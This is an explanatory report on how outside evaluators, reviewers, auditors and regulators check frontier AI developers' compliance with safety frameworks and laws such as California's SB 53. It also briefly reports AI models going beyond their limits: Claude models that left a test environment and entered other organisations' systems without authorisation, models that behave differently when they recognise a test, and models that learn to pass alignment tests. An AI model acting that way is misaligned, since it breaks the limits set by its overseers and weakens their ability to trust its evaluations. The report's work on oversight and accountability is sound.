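# Third-party evaluators and reviewers of frontier AI models, and the shared understanding of compliance rules they need

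## Frontier models, safety commitments and why outsiders check them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose models do many kinds of work, such as writing text and software, answering scientific questions and carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision. The companies that train frontier models are called developers, and the best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Developers have published promises about how they will handle the dangers of their models, and new laws back some of those promises. Third-party evaluators and reviewers are outside organisations that test the models, or judge the developer's evidence and conduct, to find out whether the developer keeps its promises and obeys those laws.

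Definitions of a frontier model vary. Companies that signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul defined it as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced ones (archived in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). This definition moves with the technology, but applying it requires first measuring what a model can do. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning (archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers can calculate that number in advance, but it tracks ability only loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than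 30 countries and international bodies, points out that developers can now improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training count.

The rules that outsiders check mostly concern rare and very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A risk does not count if it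 comes from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' own documents address similar risks, and only a minority deal with matters such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

Some of this is conjecture, but there is evidence for parts of it. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. None of the incidents Mascellino describes comes close to California's threshold for a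 catastrophe, but in each one a model went beyond the limits of its test.

### Safety frameworks, thresholds and risk reports

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a test finds one. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or some other step.

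Suppose, for example, that a developer commits in its framework that if a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, the developer will not release it until outside specialists have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The ability to break into the network is the capability threshold, and holding back the release is the step that follows. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of pairing an if-then commitment.

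Frameworks differ a good deal in where they set thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model at its "Critical" level until the safeguards met a set standard. Meta would not release a model at its "High" level and would stop developing one at "Critical". Nvidia scored models from one to five and required a detailed risk assessment and an independent committee's approval for any model with the top score. xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. The same dangerous ability could therefore block a release at one company and lead to a committee review at another. Few of the frameworks set explicit numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

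A developer can also be required to act before anyone has shown that its model crossed a threshold. The developers that strengthened their safeguards in 2025 did so while still uncertain. Some had early warnings from their tests, and others could not rule out that further testing would show their model had crossed the threshold. A reviewer checking such a decision has to consider both what the model can do and how much uncertainty the framework allows.

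A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Unlike the framework, which is a plan made in advance, it covers particular models at a particular date. It describes what the tests found, which safeguards are in place, and why the developer considers the remaining risk low or acceptable. It goes further than a "system card", the summary of test results and basic facts about training and limitations that developers commonly publish with a new model. Readers of a risk report have to judge the reasoning as well as the results. When a test finds nothing dangerous, the model may be harmless, or the test may have been too weak to find the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating an absence of identified risks as proof of low risk.

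### Why a developer's own word is not enough

The developer usually chooses the tests. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that no one forces companies to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules". Kahn adds that customers and governments have to trust what the companies say about their own tests. Brundage is an advocate for external audits. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for them, and one of its donors is an insurer that writes standards for AI. But the technical evidence supports his view that it matters who designs a test. Bengio and colleagues report that the outcome of red-teaming, in which a team looks for a model's weaknesses and ways to misuse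 it, can change with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently then. For both reasons, a developer can get a reassuring result without intending to mislead anyone.

Developers also hold most of the evidence. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during its development and how it did on internal tests, and much of this never becomes public. A company's most capable systems may be unavailable to anyone outside it. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment, as a sceptic could in many sciences, because they would have to train a comparable model, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading one at hundreds of millions of dollars.

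The developer also gains from a favourable result. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. At the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable. Britain still lacked one in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models but is not a regulator. The committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action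 when the government and company assessments differ.

Developers argue, among other things, that outsiders lack context. The people who built a model know how earlier versions behaved, which odd results came from a faulty test, and what other safeguards surround the model in use. An outside reviewer with a few weeks and a partial view may raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. The argument has some merit, since Bengio and colleagues note that red teams with limited access or resources often fail to find bugs. But that is a reason to give reviewers more access and time, not to leave the judgement with the developer alone.

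The other part is security. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are valuable and dangerous to lose, and every additional person or computer with access to them is another route for theft. A detailed public account of how someone defeated a safeguard could also help the next attacker. Bengio and colleagues accept intellectual property, competitive advantage and security as legitimate reasons for companies to withhold information about their training data, but add that secrecy can also hide problematic practices. The companies at Seoul said they would be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would still share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. California's legislature took a similar approach to documents that developers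 must publish. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Security is a good reason to be careful about who the reviewers are and how they work, but a much weaker reason to have no reviewers at all.

### From voluntary promises to duties

The first safety frameworks appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research non-profit METR. That November, at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to let the British institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given it access, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*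 (2024).

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. They promised much less about outside checking. Each company would explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public took part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its framework, so a company could keep the promise by explaining that none of them did. In the UK government's *Historic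 first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

Four more companies joined later, and by the time of METR's survey twelve had published frameworks. In February 2026, however, Bengio and colleagues reported that external assessments of whether developers complied with their frameworks "so far remain limited". They said this was because most of the frameworks were recent, little information was public, and no standardised external audits existed. They expected adherence to vary between companies and between areas of risk, and cited a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. For most frameworks, then, outsiders could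 not tell from the public record at the start of 2026 whether the developer had done what it promised.

By then legislators had begun to turn the promises into legal duties. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, after its legislature found that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), three of the experts behind the state's earlier report on AI policy said the act moved towards the principle of "trust but verify". New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models.

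The United States government has so far kept to voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord under which each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves". In December the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

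Outside checking will therefore increase, and much of it will assess developers against their own written commitments. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. It also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Whether a company has broken the law now depends partly on wording it first chose for a voluntary document.

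Suppose the developer in the invented example tests its model twenty times against a well-defended network. The model gets in twice, both times after an engineer restarted a crashed program. The developer concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, because a person helped it, and releases the model. A reviewer with the same logs concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, because restarting a crashed program is not help with breaking into a network. They agree on the facts and the framework's wording but disagree on whether the developer has complied. When a rule has two reasonable readings, it is unclear what complying with it means.

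## Evaluators, reviewers, auditors and regulators

In the invented example of the network test, someone has to run the twenty attacks, and someone has to decide whether restarting a crashed program counts as human help. The first job requires technical skill and access to the model, while the second requires only the logs and the developer's framework. Different organisations may do these two jobs, and what an organisation calls itself doesn't reliably show which one it does.

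Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and its early statement of aims, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, lists model testing as one of five kinds of audit, alongside audits of training, deployment, security and governance. Accountants use "audit" more narrowly, for work that ends in a formal opinion, and this report does the same to avoid confusion. An evaluator is an outside party that tests a model itself. A reviewer judges the developer's argument, evidence or conduct. An auditor is a reviewer engaged to give a formal opinion on whether the developer met stated criteria. A regulator is a public body with legal power to enforce a rule.

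Four questions help classify an organisation as an evaluator, reviewer, auditor or regulator: what does it examine, against what standard, for whom, and what can it do if the result is bad?

A third-party review may examine the model, the developer's argument about the model, the developer's conduct, or its internal controls, which are the procedures meant to ensure that staff follow its framework (for example, a rule that two managers must approve every release). One of these can be in order while another is not. For example, a developer may skip a test that its framework required and still release a harmless model, or follow every step and release a dangerous one because the framework overlooked the danger.

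The standard a reviewer applies matters as much as what is being reviewed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. The reviewers chose the criteria themselves and applied them to the documents, not to the models. A developer could score badly while keeping every promise in a very modest framework, so a low score does not show that a developer broke a rule.

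Evaluations differ in who commissions them and who gets to read them. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, separates first-party evaluation, done in-house, from second-party evaluation, done under contract, and third-party evaluation, done independently. By these definitions, many evaluators that the industry calls third parties are second parties, because the developer engages them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that only the company being verified and the body overseeing the verifier should receive the full findings. A business that uses the model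 would learn how it performs in that business's own setting, but would not see the developer's trade secrets.

These roles differ most in their power. An evaluator can usually only report its findings, publicly if its terms allow. An auditor can refuse to give a favourable opinion, and a regulator can impose consequences that the developer has not agreed to.

| Body | Main role | What it examines | Against what | For whom | Power if the result is bad |
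|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluator and reviewer | Models; developers' risk reports and safeguards | Its own tests; the developer's claims | Developers and the public | Can publish its view |
| Apollo Research | Evaluator | Models, especially for scheming | Its own tests | Developers and the public | Can report its findings |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government evaluator | Models | Its own tests of dangerous abilities | Governments | Can advise; cannot block a release |
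| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Government evaluator | Models, with a focus on national security | Government tests | Federal government | Can advise; cannot block a release |
| AVERI | Promoter of audits | How audits should work | Standards it helps to write | Developers, auditors and lawmakers | Persuasion only |
| Commercial audit firm | Auditor | Controls, records and written claims | Criteria fixed beforehand | The client and readers of the opinion | Can qualify or withhold its opinion |
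| EU AI Office | Regulator | Models, documents and conduct | The EU's AI Act | The European public | Can demand information and pursue fines |
| State attorney general | Law enforcer | Conduct and public statements | State law | The state's public | Can sue for penalties |

### Three functions of outside assessment

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how member companies use outside assessments. It groups these practices by what they add to the developers' own work, under three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

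Confirmation means checking work the developer has already done. An assessor can rerun the developer's tests, usually those with results that were surprising or close to a threshold. This sometimes exposes coding errors or biased scoring, but it requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes are often difficult to obtain. An assessor can also judge, without rerunning the tests, whether they measure the right thing. Hacking puzzles, for instance, may measure how well a model solves puzzles more than how well it can attack real systems. A test can also be so easy that it gives no warning, or so hard that it misses dangers the model already poses. Finally, an assessor can follow the developer's argument from test results to release decision, looking for gaps such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence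 of safety. This catches bad reasoning, but the developer's documents describe how the safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they actually work. Evaluators rerun tests, and reviewers do the other two kinds of confirmation.

For robustness, the assessor uses its own methods. The forum gives two examples. METR has built sets of tasks to measure how well models can do AI research on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Robustness also includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming, of a model's safeguards. A conclusion deserves more confidence if several groups reach it using different methods. However, the forum warns that the quality of outside methods varies and that few people know both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity. It also lets a developer's own staff do this work if they are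 independent enough of the main testing team, which is a very loose definition of an outside assessment.

Supplementation means giving the developer expertise or extra labor. A biosecurity specialist might design a test for the developer's own use, or an experienced hacker might judge whether a model's abilities would matter in a real attack. Their main role is not to judge the developer's claims, so saying that "outside experts took part in testing" is weak evidence of outside scrutiny unless the developer explains what the experts did.

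In the invented example, an assessor confirming the result would repeat the twenty attacks under the same conditions. An assessor checking robustness would test the model against the network with different tools and instructions, and one supplementing the developer's staff might have helped build the network.

The forum's report excludes "regulatory compliance assessments" and broader AI auditing without giving a reason. A likely reason is that the report describes a voluntary practice. The forum's members decide when to bring in an assessor, for what purpose and how deep the assessment goes, whereas a regulator applies a law that the developer did not choose and may do so at an inconvenient time. All three functions help to establish what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, while a compliance assessment determines whether the developer did what a rule required, which requires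 interpreting the rule. A developer can be right that its model is safe and still have broken the law by publishing a required document late. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, draws a similar boundary, covering evaluation companies and independent researchers but not regulators or law enforcement.

An assessor may find possible evidence of a legal breach even if they had no legal question in mind and the developer ordered the work only to improve its tests. According to the forum, one use of confirmation is to check whether a developer's evaluations "match internal requirements". In California, a large developer must now follow its published framework by law, so if those requirements also appear in the framework, a mismatch could be evidence that the developer broke the law.

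### Auditors and the case for having them

AVERI, Miles Brundage's non-profit, promotes audits more than it conducts them. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", although it plans some pilot audits with companies. Its staff study how audits could work, build tools for them and helped write a first standard for evaluators, which Brundage regards as only a "bronze standard". He models part of this work on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s to inspect the firms that audit companies' accounts. AVERI has none of the board's formal powers and would have to rely on what he calls "soft pressure".

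AVERI promotes frontier AI auditing, which is broader than testing a model. Brundage defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. It also requires deep and secure access to information the developer does not publish. An auditor working to that definition would need to understand company records and model behaviour equally well.

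Commercial audit firms start with the records. They have long experience of checking whether a company's procedures exist and whether its staff follow them, and much of that experience applies to AI developers. A firm could establish whether the right managers approved a release, or whether a test took place before the release date, without knowing how to attack a network. Judging whether the test was any good is harder, and the firm would need its own specialists or an evaluator's help. The six companies that signed the federal accord face this choice now as they look for external auditors.

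Some people who favour outside scrutiny think the word "auditor" overstates what an outside reviewer can do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A developer can point to good scores on tests of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developer intended), but training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests.

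Her objection applies most strongly to a general opinion that a model is safe, and less to a narrow opinion that a developer ran the test it promised, on the version it released, and recorded the result accurately. An auditor can already give a useful narrow opinion, provided nobody mistakes it for a general one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the purpose of outside tests in similarly modest terms, as providing "additional evidence" for claims about abilities and safeguards.

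### The British and American institutes

The British and American governments each have a body that tests frontier models but does not regulate them. The British one, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it published in October 2024, describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. To do this, the institute designs and runs tests that measure abilities that may pose risks.

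The institute does not certify models. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a critical essay, treats the institute's statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety" as a damaging admission. It argues that if an evaluator cannot show that a model is safe, relying on evaluators leaves the public to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company ought to prove that it is safe. This is a fair objection to a policy of allowing releases unless a test finds a problem, but it is less convincing as an objection to testing. A government that wanted developers to prove their models safe would still need people who could tell whether the proof was sound.

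The American body, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost two directors in 2026 and has no permanent one. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes, while others think that closeness to the president might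 bring the centre more money and attention.

The centre gets access to models through agreements with developers. It signed the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow the centre to test models before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In June, a House of Representatives committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself give it power over developers.

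A separate federal scheme deals with hacking. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed in June, told officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers (Federal Register). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In August the administration said that the tests were ready, but a White House official would not immediately say what they measured or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September the framework was still unpublished (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders could not then tell what standard the government was applying or whether it was the same for every company.

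Regulators and law enforcers can act without the developer's consent. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, can demand information, and fines may follow. In California, the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53. Neither needs to be expert at testing models, since both can use the work of people who are. But they do have to say what the law requires, which evaluators usually don't.

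### Cases that blur the roles

An evaluator can find a dangerous ability without judging whether anyone broke a rule. In the invented example, its report might give only the number of break-ins and the engineer's part in each. The evaluator may never have read the developer's framework and may not know what safeguards the released model will have. Its finding is only about the model, so a reviewer still has to compare it with the threshold before anyone can say whether the developer complied.

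The evaluator can still decide the matter by accident through its choice of words. If it writes in its summary that the model broke in "without human help", it adopts the reviewer's reading of the framework, whereas "with human help" adopts the developer's. It is safer to record exactly what the engineer did and leave the label to whoever is responsible for interpreting the rule. An evaluator that knows the wording of the threshold in advance can also design its test to avoid the problem, for example by restarting crashed programs automatically.

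A government institute that tests models by agreement with developers is another awkward case. Its staff are public officials and may have access to secret information, so a developer is likely to take their findings seriously. But the institute has no legal remedy if the developer refuses it a model or ignores a bad result. The American order explicitly preserves this position. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

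In practice, the word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before any advanced model's release would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does. A developer that depends on government goodwill for contracts or export permissions may not feel free to refuse a request. Such informal pressure is still a poor substitute for legal power, because it comes with no published standard or right of appeal. Another proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The evaluators might run the same tests the centre runs today, but the Secretary could then stop a release based on the results.

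METR blurs the roles in a different way, because it both tests models and reviews what developers write about them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how METR used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. METR has also separately reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Combining the roles is useful because someone who has spent months trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of models is well placed to judge whether a developer's reassuring test result means anything, and a reviewer who can run further tests can check a doubtful claim instead of taking it on trust.

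A problem arises when a developer's risk report relies on tests that the reviewer ran, because the reviewer is then partly reviewing its own work and may be slow to see flaws in it. Financial auditors have long had rules against auditing accounts they helped prepare, for much the same reason. In frontier AI, there are too few qualified organisations to forbid the combination outright. A workable alternative would be for the organisation to state its role in each piece of work and to have someone else examine any of its tests that the developer's argument depends on.

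### What developers do with the findings

Most evaluators cannot compel a developer to act, so their influence depends on whether developers respond voluntarily. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence of such responses in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

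Most of those findings did not call for a response. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then searched the public record for a specific and proportionate response from the developer, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the developer had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

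The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They could document some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of warnings that companies ignored, because it would also include any faults that developers fixed quietly or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator. Companies have ordinary reasons for both, including not wanting to alert attackers to a weakness. The researchers also had to judge which findings the developers' frameworks would treat as hazards, and a developer might dispute some of those judgements. A missing response is a breach only if a rule required a response.

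Even so, the result suggests that publicity alone won't keep developers in line. Publicity works only if outsiders can see whether a company has acted, and in most of these cases they could not. Casper and his co-authors compared evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The least demanding of these would be a duty to reply. A developer that received a serious finding would have to state, within a fixed time, what it had done about it or why it had done nothing. Details that might help an attacker would go in a confidential version. This would not let the evaluator block a release, but a later reviewer could tell whether the developer had quietly fixed the problem or done nothing.

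## What a finding of compliance consists of

A reviewer takes six steps to reach a finding that a developer complied with a rule. The reviewer identifies which text applies, decides what it means, turns that reading into a criterion (a test that evidence can pass or fail), gathers the evidence, judges whether any shortfall matters, and gives an opinion. Competent and honest reviewers can disagree at any step, so their disagreements are not always about what the rule means.

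### Six steps from rule to opinion

The invented developer promised not to release a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided until outside specialists have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. Suppose its next model repeatedly breaks into such networks unaided, so everybody agrees that it has crossed the threshold. The developer hires three outside specialists, who attack the safeguards and report that they could not get past them. It then releases the model, and a reviewer has to say whether it kept its promise.

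The reviewer first establishes which version of the framework applies. If the developer revised it between the specialists' work in May and the release in July, one reviewer may apply the May version and another the July version. The choice would matter if the revision changed "outside specialists" to "qualified specialists", which could include the developer's own staff. Such disagreements are usually easy to settle, because frameworks are dated and a careful developer states when a revision takes effect.

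The reviewers must then interpret the word "release". Two weeks before the specialists finished, the developer gave twenty business customers early access to the model. The developer waited as it had promised if "release" means making a model available to the public, but broke its promise if it means giving access to anyone outside the company. Both readings have some merit. Companies commonly distinguish a preview from a release, but a customer with early access could misuse the model as easily as a member of the public. The reviewers agree on the facts and the wording but interpret the wording differently, so further evidence will not settle their disagreement.

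Even if both reviewers adopt the narrower reading, they still need a criterion for "tried and failed". One of them requires each specialist to have spent at least 40 hours attacking the safeguards that the developer actually released, without getting usable help with a break-in. The other wants 200 hours, because real attackers have months. Both agree that the promise calls for a serious attempt, but they still disagree about what the rule requires. Their disagreement is now about a number, so it is easier to notice and negotiate.

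To apply the 40-hour criterion, a reviewer would look at contracts, timesheets, the specialists' notes, and records of which version they attacked. One reviewer might accept the developer's summary of the timesheets. Another might interview the specialists and learn that one of them lost most of a day waiting for a working account. The two reviewers would disagree about a fact, and could resolve the disagreement by checking more evidence.

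The evidence shows that two specialists worked 50 hours each and the third worked 36. The reviewer has to decide whether the missing four hours are material. Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for auditors, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people who will use the auditor's report. Besides the size of a fault, the auditor considers whether it was intentional, how serious the consequences of breaking the rule would be, and whether several small faults add up to a large one. The standard gives the example of an organisation that obeyed nine provisions of a law and broke the tenth. It offers no formula for deciding whether that organisation complied with the law as a whole, so the auditor has to weigh how important the tenth provision is and how it relates to the other nine. Illinois law raises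 a similar question with the words "substantially complied". In the invented case, the four hours probably don't matter if the third specialist had run out of ideas, but they might matter a good deal if she had set them aside for the weakest safeguard.

Finally, the reviewer gives an opinion. Two reviewers who agree on everything so far may still word it differently. One might write that the developer complied, and the other that it complied except for the third specialist's hours.

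A reader who sees only the opinion cannot tell that the result depended on the meaning of "release". The IAASB says it may be relevant for auditors to disclose significant interpretations they made in applying the criteria, but it does not require this. In frontier AI, auditors should always disclose them, because many of the rules are new and no court has interpreted them.

### What makes a criterion suitable

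The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote ISAE 3000 for work other than auditing past financial accounts, such as checking a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law. A commercial audit firm that reviewed an AI developer would probably follow this standard or a national equivalent.

Before accepting the work, the auditor must determine that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable to readers. Relevant criteria produce results that help readers make decisions, so the 40-hour criterion is relevant only if longer attempts find more weaknesses. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could change those decisions. A criterion that counted hours but ignored which version the specialists attacked would be incomplete. Reliable criteria allow "reasonably consistent evaluation" by similarly qualified practitioners, in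 the words of ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. A criterion that the developer chose after seeing the timesheets would hardly be neutral.

Vague rules lack reliability. The IAASB states that "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria, and that without suitable ones any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". But two precise measures of the same thing can also give different results. In the standard's example, one person measures customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved and another by the number of repeat purchases over three months.

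An auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable must try to get them changed and, if that fails, decline the work unless the law requires the auditor to do it. The auditor may instead report only on the part of the subject that has suitable criteria and make that limit clear. An auditor who discovers the problem after starting must consider withdrawing, and an auditor who continues cannot give a clean opinion. Criteria that a law prescribes are presumed suitable unless something indicates otherwise. A developer in California seems to have only a weak argument that this presumption covers its framework, because the law now obliges it to follow the framework but the legislature never approved the wording.

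It also matters who measures the company against the criteria. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the company measures itself and reports the result, which the auditor then checks. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the company. If a developer declares that it followed its framework and hires an auditor to check that declaration, the declaration already relies on the developer's interpretation of the framework's rules, which the auditor can reject only after noticing it.

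### Levels of assurance and kinds of opinion

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states positively that the company "has complied, in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, perhaps relying more on questions to staff and testing fewer records, and states only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company failed to comply. The report must warn readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

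Limited assurance ranges from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. An auditor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. The level of assurance also does not change what counts as material. If the missing four hours are material under reasonable assurance, they are material under limited assurance too, although the auditor is less likely to discover them under limited assurance.

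At either level, the auditor can give four kinds of opinion. An unqualified opinion, which the IAASB calls "unmodified", is favourable without reservation. A qualified opinion is favourable "except for" a stated matter, such as the third specialist's hours. An adverse opinion means that the fault is both material and pervasive, as it would be if all three specialists had attacked an old version of the safeguards and none of their work applied to the released model. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion because crucial evidence is missing, for example if the developer lost the timesheets and the specialists won't answer questions.

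None of these fits well when the evidence is complete but the rule has two reasonable readings. The standard would treat this as a problem with the criteria, which can lead to a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. But a reader who saw a disclaimer might assume that the developer had hidden its records, so the auditor would need to explain that the problem was the rule's wording.

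### The expectation gap

Readers can misunderstand an opinion even if the auditor did everything properly. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an audit promises and what it actually promises. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a study by ACCA, another accountants' body, traces the term to 1974. ACCA surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries, and only 34% correctly identified the auditor's role, which is to state an opinion on whether a company's accounts give a true and fair view. Some 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job as they should.

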